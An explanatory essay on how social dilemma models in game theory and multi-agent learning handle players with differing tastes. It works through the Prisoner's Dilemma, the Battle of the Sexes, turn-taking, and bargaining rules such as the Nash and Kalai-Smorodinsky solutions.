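# Cooperation between agents with different tastes: what social dilemma models leave out

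## What a social dilemma model assumes

A social dilemma is a situation in which everyone does better if all cooperate, yet each person has a reason not to. For example, fishers who share a lake all gain if they all limit their catch, but each gains a little more by ignoring the limit. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has several small models of such situations, which economists, biologists, psychologists and computer scientists have long used to study cooperation. These models are less suited to a problem like that of two people who want to watch a film together when one prefers a romance and the other a comedy. They have to agree on a film, but neither has anything to gain by cheating.

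In game theory, a game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a numerical payoff for each player at every possible result, with higher numbers being better for that player. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sorts games by how far the players' payoffs rise and fall together. In games of pure common interest, whatever raises one player's payoff also raises the others'. In games of pure conflicting interest, such as chess, one player's gain is always the other's loss. The great majority of games fall between these two and have mixed motives. If two players have two strategies each, and games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the four results, there are 144 different games, and nearly all of them contain some common interest. Adding a third player usually gives at least one pair a reason to work together, even if only against the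 third.

Social dilemmas have mixed motives, and so does choosing a film together. An exercise in *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of a Cooperative AI Foundation study course, lists both people fishing from one lake and two friends who want to meet in town but slightly prefer different places. Researchers do not always distinguish these two kinds of problem. *A Brief Overview of Social Dilemmas*, by Cheang, Brandão and Sichman, introduces mixed-motive games as a collection "often called social dilemmas", which applies the name of one kind of mixed-motive game to all of them.

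### The Prisoner's Dilemma in numbers

The prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, is named after a story about two arrested robbers who can each confess or stay silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) has a second story with the same structure, which is more useful here because the two people in it have different tastes. Bill's cap is blue and Rose's is red, but each likes the other's colour better. Each would be happiest with both caps, and would rather have a cap in the less appealing colour than go without. Each decides separately whether to give their cap to the other or keep it.

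Suppose each person values the cap they have at 1 and the other cap at 3. A payoff matrix lists the four results, with Bill's payoff first in each cell.

| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Bill keeps** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 3 by giving and 4 by keeping. If Rose keeps, Bill gets 0 by giving and 1 by keeping. Keeping is better for Bill either way, and the same is true for Rose, so if each pursues their own payoff, both keep their caps and get 1. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player gains by changing their own choice alone.

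Both players would also prefer the swap to mutual keeping, since it gives each of them 3. Economists call an outcome Pareto-optimal if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another, so mutual keeping is not Pareto-optimal. The other three outcomes are, including the two in which one person gets both caps, because Pareto-optimality is a test for waste and not for fairness.

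### Greed, fear and taking turns

The four payoffs have standard names. R is the reward each player gets for mutual cooperation, T the temptation payoff of a player who defects against a cooperator, S the sucker's payoff of the cooperator in that case, and P the punishment for mutual defection. In the cap game R is 3, T is 4, S is 0 and P is 1. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call a two-player game a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

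- R > P: mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation is better than cooperating with a defector.
- 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation is better than an even chance of being the exploiter or the exploited.
- T > R, or P > S, or both: a player has a reason to defect.

The last condition separates two motives. Where T exceeds R the reason is greed, since defecting against a cooperator pays more than cooperating. Where P exceeds S the reason is fear, since a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting too. Three well-known games come from the possible combinations, and Leibo and colleagues illustrate them with these numbers:

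| Game | R | T | S | P | Motive to defect | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | greed and fear | both defect |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | greed | one defects, the other cooperates (two versions) |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | fear | both cooperate; both defect |

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. Going for the stag is best if the other hunter comes too, but wastes the day otherwise. Both hunters prefer the same equilibrium, but each has to trust the other to come. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face, but a crash is worse. Unlike the other games, Chicken has two equilibria that put the players at odds, because each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. They can still compromise by both swerving, which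 gives each a payoff of 3.

The third condition ensures that players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating every round. Suppose T in the Prisoner's Dilemma above were 7 instead of 4. Defection would still be the better move whatever the other player did, and mutual cooperation would still be better for both than mutual defection. But two players who took turns exploiting each other would alternate between 7 and 0, averaging 3.5 a round, while steady cooperation would give each of them 3. Cooperation in the ordinary sense would then mean taking turns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that only some definitions of the Prisoner's Dilemma include this condition. Under those that do, a researcher can treat one cell of the matrix as the cooperative outcome and count how often players reach it.

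### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma became the usual test

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the American research institute RAND, wanted to know whether real players would learn to reach the outcome now called a Nash equilibrium. They persuaded two colleagues to play a version of what is now called the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, commenting on a draft, replied that a hundred rounds are a different game from one round, because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. Albert Tucker came up with the prison story to explain the game to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. More than a thousand articles followed in the 1960s and 1970s, according to a count cited in the encyclopedia, and a Google Scholar search in 2025 returned 62,000 results.

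As Cheang and colleagues recount, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit strategies for tournaments of the repeated game. In the first tournament, he played fourteen strategies against each other, against themselves and against random moves, for 200 rounds a match. The simplest entry, Tit for Tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It also won the second tournament, which had 62 entries.

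The game is appealing partly because its argument needs few assumptions. Each player needs to know only their own payoffs to see that defecting is better, and nobody has to judge whether Bill's loss is greater than Rose's. Both players also prefer the swap to the stand-off, so the only difficulty is reaching the swap and keeping to it. An experimenter can therefore score any pair of players by their rate of cooperation, without first deciding what counts as cooperation.

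### From single moves to whole policies

Leibo and colleagues instead objected that matrix games treat cooperation as a single move. In real life, cooperating takes time, comes in degrees, and depends on skills that people have to learn, often while seeing only part of what is going on. They proposed the sequential social dilemma, in which two players act over many steps in a simulated world. Each player follows a policy, a rule that selects an action based on what the player currently sees, and cooperation and defection are properties of policies.

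One of the two worlds, Gathering, is a grid where apples grow back some time after a player picks them. Each apple is worth 1 to the player who collects it. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the grid for a while. Firing earns no reward, so its only use is to keep the other player away from the apples. The players were programs that started with no skill and learned from rewards by trial and error, a method called multi-agent reinforcement learning when several programs learn in one world. After 40 million steps of training, the programs fired often where apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and much less where apples were plentiful or removal was brief.

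To find out which dilemma this world contains, the researchers labelled peaceful policies from the plentiful, low-conflict settings as cooperative and aggressive policies from the harsh settings as defecting. They then let the policies play each other in every combination and averaged the rewards. These averages are estimates of R, T, S and P, the four entries in a two-by-two matrix. A simulated world is a sequential social dilemma if, starting from at least one of its states, the four numbers satisfy the inequalities above for a set of cooperative policies and a separate set of defecting ones. Many policies belong to neither set, because the modeller has to draw a line on a continuous scale such as how often a program fires.

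Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas. In Wolfpack, the second world, two wolves hunt a prey and earn more for a capture when both are close by. All three classic games appeared there. The step-by-step version also showed an effect of neural network size that a matrix leaves out. Larger networks, which can learn more complicated behaviour, made the programs more aggressive in Gathering, where the hard skill is aiming at a rival, and more cooperative in Wolfpack, where the hard skill is hunting together.

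### Where the symmetry comes in

For all that realism, the definition still has four payoffs for two players. Write V₁(C, D) for the total reward that player 1 can expect, with later rewards counting for slightly less, when player 1 follows a cooperative policy and player 2 a defecting one. Leibo and colleagues then define:

- R = V₁(C, C) = V₂(C, C)
- P = V₁(D, D) = V₂(D, D)
- S = V₁(C, D) = V₂(D, C)
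- T = V₁(D, C) = V₂(C, D)

The second equals sign in each line is an assumption. Mutual cooperation has to be worth as much to player 2 as to player 1, and both players have to get the same payoff when exploited. This holds in Gathering because an apple is worth 1 to whoever picks it.

In a short paragraph on asymmetrical dilemmas in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that their formal definitions apply only to symmetrical games, in which a player's reward depends on what each player does, not on which player they are. Real agents differ in what they can do, what they can perceive and what they like, and the reviewers think these differences create opportunities for a fundamentally different kind of cooperation, above all gains from trade. Joel Leibo is an author of both papers, so the admission comes from inside the research programme,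 but it has not changed general practice. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, still define social dilemmas as "symmetrical two-players normal-form games", although Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, give each player a separate R, T, S and P.

Agents can have symmetrical payoffs without having identical tastes. Bill and Rose want different caps and would both gain a little by swapping, and their payoff matrix is symmetrical because each wants the other's cap equally badly. The model can represent their difference in taste because there is only one possible swap, so they only have to decide whether to make it. If there were two possible swaps, one better for Bill and the other better for Rose, they would also have to decide which one to make, and the labels "cooperate" and "defect" don't describe that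 choice.

### Rewards, utilities and comparing people

So far "payoff" has meant either a material reward, such as money, apples or years in prison, or a utility, a number that represents how strongly a person prefers one result to another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* allows a game's consequences to be anything from a cash prize to a feeling of guilt, and treats the payoff as the player's evaluation of them.

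The difference between material reward and utility can change which game people are playing. Suppose Bill and Rose would each feel so bad about taking both caps that the result is worth 2 to them instead of 4. The payoffs in caps are unchanged, but in utilities T is now lower than R. This removes greed and turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which the two need only trust each other. An experimenter who pays people in money controls the material reward but can only estimate its utility to them. The problem hardly arises with a learning program, because its designers specify the reward that its training maximises.

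The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons* gives an example in which one scale assigns 0, 1 and 3 to three possible states of the world, and another assigns them −1, 1 and 5. The second scale is twice the first minus one, and both describe exactly the same preferences. Multiplying all of Bill's payoffs by ten also leaves his preferences unchanged. His payoffs go from 0, 1, 3 and 4 to 0, 10, 30 and 40, and he makes every choice as before, including choices between gambles. A sure 3 was exactly as good as a three-in-four chance of 4 with nothing otherwise, and a sure 30 is now exactly as good as a three-in-four chance of 40 with nothing otherwise. The game also stays the same, since keeping is still the better move, mutual keeping is still the only equilibrium, and the same three cells are Pareto-optimal.

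When Bill's payoffs are added to Rose's, the scale of each person's numbers can change which outcome has the highest total. On the original numbers, the swap has the highest total, 6, against 4 when Bill takes both caps. If Bill's numbers are multiplied by ten and Rose's stay the same, the swap totals 33 and Bill's taking both caps totals 40. A rule that picks the highest total would now leave Rose without a cap, though neither person's preferences have changed. The utilities do not show how much a cap matters to Bill compared with how much it matters to Rose, so someone has to make that interpersonal comparison to choose between the two totals.

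The step is easy to miss because the standard models are symmetrical. Leibo and colleagues read 2R > T + S as one player preferring R to an even chance of T or S. Xu and colleagues read it as a preference of the group, so that T goes to one person and S to another. With symmetrical payoffs, both readings give the same sums. With Bill's enlarged numbers, the inequality still holds for each player separately but fails for the group. The same issue arises when researchers measure success by the average reward of all players, as Du and colleagues do. This works for counting apples, but treating the average as a measure of how well off the players are assumes that an apple does each of them the same amount of good.

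Economists have long argued over whether comparisons of utility between people mean anything. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, describes the orthodox view as holding that they have no empirical meaning and are therefore impossible. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, starts with the example of a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. Anyone deciding which friend should have it will ask who would enjoy it most. This compares gains, or how much better off the ticket would make each friend, and a rule that maximises the sum of utilities requires this kind of comparison. A rule that favours the worst-off person requires comparing levels, or how well off each person is to begin with.

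Harsanyi considers the objection that nobody can look into another mind. He replies that people differ in their enjoyments for reasons, such as genes, upbringing and experience, and that someone who knows something of these can estimate what another person would feel. The estimate will often be wrong, especially across cultures, but that doesn't make it meaningless. This is persuasive for ordinary goods and misfortunes. Harsanyi is less sure about cultural pleasures, because an outsider may have no way to tell whether the admirers of some esoteric abstract art enjoy it enormously or deceive themselves. A preference for romances over comedies is easier to understand than a taste for such art, but much harder to weigh than a preference for a second cap.

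## Romance or comedy: the choice worked through

Suppose Ruth would rather see a romance and Colin would rather see a comedy. Each has to go to one of two cinemas without knowing where the other is going. Both would rather see the less appealing film together than spend the evening apart. In the matrix below, Ruth's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Colin: romance | Colin: comedy |
|---|---|---|
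| **Ruth: romance** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ruth: comedy** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Game theorists call this game the Battle of the Sexes, or Bach or Stravinsky. *Expanding the educational message conveyed by the “Battle of the Sexes” game* (Luzzati, Guarnieri and Rosa, 2025) traces it to *Games and Decisions* (1957), by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. In the original story, a man prefers a prize fight and a woman prefers a ballet, but both care more about going out together than about seeing their preferred event. The fight is worth 2 to him and 1 to her, the ballet is worth 1 to him and 2 to her, and going to different events is worth −1 to each. Adding 1 to each number gives Ruth and Colin's matrix, and the two matrices describe the same game because the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary. Bach and Stravinsky come from a later version without the gender stereotypes, in which two people choose between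 concerts.

### Three equilibria

If both go to the romance, neither gains by switching alone, because Ruth's payoff would fall from 3 to 0 and Colin's from 2 to 0. The same is true of the comedy. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, and both are Pareto-optimal, because moving from one film to the other always lowers one player's payoff by 1. Unlike players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, who agree that mutual cooperation would be better than the equilibrium they are stuck in, Ruth and Colin have two good outcomes and disagree about which is better. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call a game with this structure a bargaining problem and use the same matrix as an example.

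Ruth and Colin can't work out where to go by thinking harder. Ruth may decide to give in, reasoning that Colin is set on the comedy and that 2 is better than nothing. But Colin can reason the same way about Ruth, and then Ruth ends up at the comedy and Colin at the romance. Any argument Ruth finds for standing firm is also an argument for Colin to stand firm. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, describe a similar problem in Chicken, where each player may play their part in the equilibrium that suits them best, so that both get the worst outcome.

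The game has a third equilibrium, in which both players choose at random. Let q be the probability that Colin goes to the comedy. Ruth then expects 3(1 − q) from the romance and 2q from the comedy. If either were larger she would simply choose it, so she is willing to randomise only when the two are equal:

3(1 − q) = 2q, which gives q = 3/5.

The same calculation for Colin gives a probability of 3/5 that Ruth goes to the romance. When each picks their own favourite with probability 3/5, the four results have these chances:

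- 36%: each goes to their own favourite, and they miss each other.
- 24%: they meet at the romance.
- 24%: they meet at the comedy.
- 16%: each goes to the other's favourite, and they miss each other.

They meet 48% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 0.24 × 3 + 0.24 × 2 = 1.2. This is worse than the payoff of 2 that goes to the player who gives in at either of the other equilibria. Ruth can secure the same expected payoff of 1.2, wherever Colin goes, by going to the romance with probability 2/5.

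The mixed equilibrium is nevertheless the only one of the three that treats Ruth and Colin alike. If they can't communicate and nothing else marks out one film, they have no basis for settling on either. Other ways of randomising separately are hardly better. If each tossed their own coin, they would meet half the time and expect 1.25 each, but this would not be an equilibrium, because Ruth could expect 1.5 by always going to the romance while Colin kept tossing his coin.

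### A shared coin, or taking turns

If Ruth announces that she is going to the romance and Colin believes her, his best choice is to go too. Each therefore has a reason to announce first. Luzzati and colleagues recount Luce and Raiffa's warning that an arrogant approach could cause resentment and so change the payoffs.

Ruth and Colin can use communication more fairly by tossing one coin that both can see, then going to the romance on heads and the comedy on tails. They then always meet, and before the toss each expects (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5, more than twice what they expect from randomising separately. Nobody has to enforce the result, because if the coin shows heads and Colin expects Ruth to go to the romance, he gets 2 by going there and 0 by going elsewhere. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, in which the players follow a shared signal and none gains by ignoring it. Robert Aumann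 formalised the idea in 1974, though Luce and Raiffa had already described the coin. The coin can also be biased. If it shows heads with probability p, Ruth expects 2 + p and Colin 3 − p, so the bias can divide the advantage in any proportion.

Ruth and Colin can also randomise without a coin. The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin suggested that each could say "odd" or "even" at the same moment. They would go to one event if the words matched and the other if they didn't. As long as Colin picks his word at random, Ruth's choice doesn't affect the odds. But Luzzati and colleagues think people are very likely to argue for their own favourite instead, which turns the conversation into a negotiation. A signal also works only if each expects the other to follow it, and there are still equilibria in which both ignore the coin.

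When the choice comes up every week, alternating gives the same average of 2.5 without relying on chance, and it avoids the run of five comedies that a fair coin will sometimes produce. For a single evening, only the coin gives them equal prospects.

Both films give a total payoff of 5, as does any coin toss or rota between them, while separate evenings total 0. Maximising the sum therefore favours an evening together but doesn't determine which film Ruth and Colin should see. Even the tie depends on an interpersonal comparison of payoffs, since multiplying Colin's by ten would put the comedy ahead, 32 to 23.

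An impartial welfare function, meaning a rule for scoring group outcomes that ignores who is who, gives the romance and the comedy the same score. If the score is the lower of the two expected payoffs, the fair coin gets 2.5 and either film gets 2. If the score is the sum of the payoffs, the coin only ties with the films, so Stastny and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that every impartial welfare function recommends the fair coin in symmetric games like this one.

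### Testing the game against the inequalities

To test whether the film choice is a social dilemma, we have to decide which move counts as cooperation. Suppose it is going to the romance. For Ruth, R is then 3, P is 2, and S and T are both 0. All the conditions hold for her, with fear as the motive to defect, so the game looks to her like a Stag Hunt with the romance as the stag. For Colin, R is 2 and P is 3, so he does better under mutual "defection" than mutual "cooperation". This breaks the first condition, even in Demir and colleagues' version, which tests each player's payoffs separately. If going to the comedy counts as cooperation instead, the players' positions swap, so each can sincerely describe their own favourite as the cooperative choice.

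We can label each player's choice "insist" or "concede" instead of naming the film, so that each move means the same for both players. A player insists by going to their own favourite film and concedes by going to the other player's.

| | Colin concedes | Colin insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth concedes** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |
| **Ruth insists** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

If conceding counts as cooperation, then T = 3, S = 2, and R = P = 0. These are the four conditions that Leibo and colleagues require:

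| Condition | In the film choice | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| R > P | 0 > 0 | no |
| R > S | 0 > 2 | no |
| 2R > T + S | 0 > 5 | no |
| T > R or P > S | 3 > 0 or 0 > 2 | yes, through greed |

Only the condition about temptation holds, and here the temptation is harmless. If Colin concedes, Ruth's insisting raises her payoff from 0 to 3 and his from 0 to 2, because two people who both concede miss each other just as surely as two who both insist. Colin, the "sucker", therefore gets his second-best outcome. Counting insistence as cooperation instead swaps S and T, and the same three conditions fail.

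This result does not depend on the zeros for separate evenings. Suppose each player instead gets 1 for seeing their favourite film alone and 0 for seeing the other alone. Going to either film together is still an equilibrium, and at least two of the first three conditions fail, whichever move counts as cooperation.

The film choice reverses the inequality in the third condition, since the two unequal outcomes total far more than two mutual concessions. A condition meant to exclude turn-taking therefore excludes a game in which taking turns is the obvious solution. In *How individuals learn to take turns*, Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues treat the reversed inequality as the sign of a different kind of cooperation. They conjecture that when a game is repeated often enough, players tend to alternate if T + S exceeds 2R and to make the same move if it does not.

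Game theorists call games of this kind Leader and Hero. Fort and Sicardi, in *Evolutionary Markovian Strategies in 2 x 2 Spatial Games*, derive both from Chicken, where T > R > S > P. If the reward for mutual concession (R) falls below the payoff of conceding alone (S), Chicken becomes Leader, with T > S > R > P. In their example, two drivers wait on opposite sides of a busy road for a gap big enough for one car. Both do better if one of them goes first than if both wait. If S then rises above T, the game becomes Hero. Apart from the tie between R and P, the film choice is Leader when conceding counts as cooperation and Hero when insisting does. Unlike Chicken, the film choice has no compromise in which both give way.

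Altruism does not settle the choice of film either. *Classification by decomposition* (Böörs, Wängberg and colleagues, 2021) defines an altruistic equilibrium as an outcome in which neither player could raise the other's payoff by changing their own move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is mutual cooperation, so two altruists would both cooperate. In the film choice, seeing either film together is both an altruistic equilibrium and a Nash equilibrium. If each cared only about the other's enjoyment, Ruth would want the comedy and Colin the romance, and they would face the same game with their roles swapped.

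### Do payoffs leave out taste?

One complaint about social dilemma models is that they leave out taste because they contain only payoffs. Whether this is right depends on what the payoffs represent.

If the payoffs are utilities, the complaint is mistaken. The matrix records Ruth's preference for romances as the difference between her 3 and her 2, and Colin's preference for comedies as the difference between his. It leaves out the reasons for these preferences, such as a childhood spent watching romances with a grandmother, but any reason that affects how much Ruth wants to see a film is already reflected in her payoff for it.

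Suppose instead that a designer gives each player 1 point when both see the same film, whichever it is, and 0 when they see different films. The players still have to choose the same film, but they no longer have anything to disagree about. Böörs and colleagues call a game in which both players always get the same payoff a common-interest game. The disagreement also disappears if the designer gives each player the average of the two original payoffs, because both then get 2.5 from either film. A learning program trained on such a score has no preference between the films. People who played for the points would still have their tastes, and might make choices that the points do not explain. Here the complaint is justified, because the designer has replaced two different preferences with one shared score.

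The complaint is also justified for research that studies only games with the R, T, S, P pattern. The film choice doesn't fit that pattern, so such research leaves it out. Payoffs could describe the choice, so the gap comes from which games researchers select. Stastny and colleagues make this criticism of multi-agent learning, where researchers typically study mixed-motive games with a single cooperative outcome that all players can accept.

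A careless modeller can misstate a taste even in a matrix of utilities. Luzzati and colleagues noticed that Luce and Raiffa's payoffs do not quite fit their story. The man much prefers the fight, but if he goes out alone he gets −1 at either event, as though his taste mattered only in company. Ruth and Colin's zeros have the same problem. Luzzati and colleagues therefore build each payoff from two parts, one for the event and one for company. If a favourite film is worth 4, the other film 0, and company 5, the payoffs are 9 and 5 when the players meet, and 4 each when both go alone to their favourites. Meeting at either film is still an equilibrium. If company is worth only 3, each player does better at their own favourite wherever the other goes, so they spend the evening apart.

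The same method shows how much depends on having only two options. With company at 5 again, suppose there is a third film that each would value at 2. Seeing it together gives each of them 7, the same as the average payoff from a coin toss between the romance and the comedy. Seeing any of the three films together gives a total of 14, so comparing totals still does not favor any of them, but only the third gives both players the same payoff. Couples who can find such a film therefore have a compromise that the original game lacked.

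### Opposite tastes and unequal stakes

Published descriptions of the Battle of the Sexes disagree about whether it is symmetric. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* uses it as an example of asymmetry, because the two players get different payoffs from the same event. *Mapping Power Relations* (2025) gives the 3, 2 / 2, 3 matrix and calls it symmetric. The disagreement is only about the definition of symmetry, and Tewolde and colleagues set out both versions. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 definition, a game is totally symmetric if swapping the players, while every action keeps its name, leaves the payoffs unchanged. The film choice fails this test, since Ruth gets 3 from a shared romance and Colin gets 2. Nash's 1951 definition also allows the actions to be renamed. The payoffs match if Ruth's romance corresponds to Colin's comedy, and her comedy to his romance. The insist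 and concede table applies this renaming, so it is totally symmetric.

Opposite tastes of equal strength therefore leave a game symmetric in this sense. Neither player has a stronger position or a better claim, and a fair coin treats them equally. Unequal stakes can break the symmetry. Stastny and colleagues compare the film matrix with one in which, in Ruth and Colin's terms, the romance gives Ruth 4 and Colin 1, and the comedy gives each of them 2. No outcome gives Colin 4 and Ruth 1, so renaming the actions cannot make this game symmetric. Impartial rules can now disagree, because the romance has the higher total, 5 to 4, but the comedy is better for the worse-off player.

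Some of this inequality depends on the units. Doubling Colin's payoffs in the second matrix makes them 2 for the romance and 4 for the comedy, against Ruth's 4 and 2. The game is then symmetric again, although his preferences have not changed. The payoffs therefore do not support the claim that Ruth has more at stake than Colin unless one unit means the same for both of them.

Other inequalities hold whatever units are used. Suppose the romance is worth 3 to Ruth and 1 to Colin, the comedy is worth 2 to Ruth and 4 to Colin, and separate evenings are worth 0 to both. Measured from that zero, Colin values his favourite film four times as much as the other, while Ruth values hers only one and a half times as much. Colin therefore cares more about the film, relative to his own wish for company, than Ruth does relative to hers. This comparison uses only ratios within each person's own numbers,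 so it does not show that Colin would enjoy the comedy more than Ruth would enjoy the romance.

Stakes can also be unequal when tastes are not opposed. Demir and colleagues give the example of two prisoners, one of whom has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. That prisoner is worse off in every outcome, but both still prefer mutual silence to mutual confession and are still tempted to confess. The game is still an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, and the prisoners don't disagree, as Ruth and Colin do, about which outcome to settle on.

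### How repeated dilemmas contain the same choice

In *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, Demski argues that the film choice and the social dilemma usually occur together in practice. In Demski's version of the film choice, two friends want to meet at a pub but have different favourites.

Most real dilemmas repeat, so a threat to stop cooperating can keep cooperation going. According to the folk theorem, such threats can make almost any pattern of cooperation an equilibrium, provided it gives each player more than they could secure alone and the players care enough about the future. Some of these patterns are Pareto-optimal, and the players rank them differently.

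Suppose Bill and Rose face the cap choice from the Prisoner's Dilemma every week. They get 3 each if they swap and 1 each if both keep their caps. If only one gives, the giver gets 0 and the other gets 4. Bill announces that he will give in two weeks out of three, that he expects Rose to give every week, and that he will never give again if she fails to. If she accepts, he averages 3⅓ and she averages 2. She is being exploited, but 2 is better than the 1 she would get if cooperation broke down. Rose could make the opposite demand, with the payoffs reversed. If both make their demands and carry out their threats, they end up keeping their caps for good.

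Like the film choice, this is a conflict over which agreement to follow. But if Bill and Rose each accept the other's terms, both give every week and get 3 each. As Demski notes, nobody has a motive to punish a partner for cooperating more than required. If the two moves are insisting and conceding, T is 3⅓, R is 3, S is 2 and P is 1, the same order as in Chicken. Unlike Ruth and Colin, Bill and Rose can therefore reach a fair agreement by both conceding. The even swap also stands out among the possible agreements because it has the highest total payoff and treats both alike. Demski replies that real games are rarely so symmetric, and that without symmetry it is much less clear which agreement is fair. This seems right, so the argument is strongest for dilemmas with unequal players.

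A reader of the essay objected that human games always end. If the players know which round is last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Another reader, Vanessa Kosoy, replied that cooperation can be an equilibrium when the number of rounds is finite but unknown. In a long game with a known end, cooperation is still close enough to an equilibrium that slightly erratic players can settle on it. The objection therefore applies mainly to short games with a known end.

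A third reader tried the claim on five textbook examples of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Climate negotiations, personal relationships and the nuclear arms race all seemed to fit the pub game well, since the parties could cooperate in several ways that favoured different sides. Doping in sport fitted when the question became what the anti-doping rules should be. Advertising by rival companies did not fit, largely because the law restricts what competitors can agree. These are one person's judgements about five cases, but they suggest that the argument does not extend to players who cannot communicate, because they have little chance to bargain over the terms of cooperation.

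The connection also runs the other way, since a film choice can turn into a social dilemma. With the original payoffs, once Ruth and Colin have agreed to take turns, neither gains by breaking the agreement. But suppose they value company at 3 and a favourite film at 4, as in the version where they end up apart. Each can either take turns or always go to their own favourite. Averaged over two evenings, the payoffs are:

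| | Colin takes turns | Colin always sees the comedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth takes turns** | 5, 5 | 3.5, 5.5 |
| **Ruth always sees the romance** | 5.5, 3.5 | 4, 4 |

All four conditions for a social dilemma now hold, and both greed and fear are present, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both do better by taking turns than by always going alone, but each is tempted to accept company on their own evenings and skip the other's.

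## When one person cares more: four rules for a fair choice

In the unequal-stakes version of the film choice, the romance is worth 4 to Ruth and 1 to Colin, the comedy is worth 2 to each, and separate evenings are worth 0 to both.

| | Colin: romance | Colin: comedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth: romance** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ruth: comedy** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Seeing either film together is still a Nash equilibrium and Pareto-optimal. But impartial rules can now favour different films, since maximising the total payoff favours the romance and maximising the payoff of whoever does worse favours the comedy. So two people who both want to be fair can disagree about what fairness requires. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, and they trained programs that followed different rules.

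Ruth and Colin can also leave the choice to chance. If they see the romance with probability p and the comedy otherwise, Ruth's expected payoff is 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p, and Colin's is p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p.

### Four rules and three answers

Economists measure what people gain from an agreement by starting at the disagreement point, which is what each person gets if they fail to agree. For Ruth and Colin this is 0, so their gains equal their payoffs. Four well-known rules give three different answers:

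- The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the payoffs, which is 4 + p. The sum is largest when p is 1, so they always see the romance and get 4 and 1.
- The egalitarian rule, from Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977), makes the smaller gain as large as possible. Colin never gains more than Ruth, so this means maximising 2 − p. They always see the comedy and get 2 each.
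- The Nash rule, from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), maximises the product of the gains, (2 + 2p)(2 − p) = 4 + 2p − 2p². This peaks when p is 1/2, so they toss a fair coin and expect 3 and 1.5. The product is then 4.5, against 4 for either film.
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, from Kalai and Smorodinsky's *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), gives both people the same fraction of the largest gain available to them, which is 4 for Ruth and 2 for Colin. Setting (2 + 2p)/4 equal to (2 − p)/2 gives a fair coin again, with each expecting three-quarters of their best.

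Maximising the product amounts to comparing percentage changes in the two payoffs. Starting from the comedy, raising p to 0.1 increases Ruth's expected payoff by 10% and reduces Colin's by 5%, so the product rises. At the fair coin, another 0.1 would add 6.7% to Ruth's and take 6.7% from Colin's, so the product can't rise any further. The result is a compromise between the utilitarian and egalitarian choices. Rachmilevitch (2023) notes that the Nash rule's choice lies between those two in any bargaining problem.

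### Adding and equalising

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, observe that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the adding of people's welfare for granted. They credit John Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for it.

One of these arguments, made by Harsanyi in 1955, concerns a planner who chooses for Ruth and Colin. All three value a lottery at the average value of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The planner is also indifferent between two options whenever Ruth and Colin both are. The planner's value for an option therefore depends only on Ruth's and Colin's utilities, and it must average across lotteries as theirs do. Harsanyi proved that only a weighted sum of the two utilities meets both conditions.

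The proof does not determine the weights. If Colin's payoffs count three times as much as Ruth's, for example, the comedy beats the romance by 8 to 7. Harsanyi argued for equal weights on the grounds that an impartial judge should imagine an equal chance of being either person. Such a judge would expect a payoff of 2.5 from the romance and 2 from the comedy, but the calculation makes sense only if both people's payoffs are in the same units.

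The planner's assumed attitude to lotteries is easier to dispute than it looks. If the planner values a coin toss between the two films at the average of their values, the toss can never be better than both. Anyone who thinks the toss is fairer than either film, because it gives each person a chance, has to deny that a group should evaluate lotteries as a single person does.

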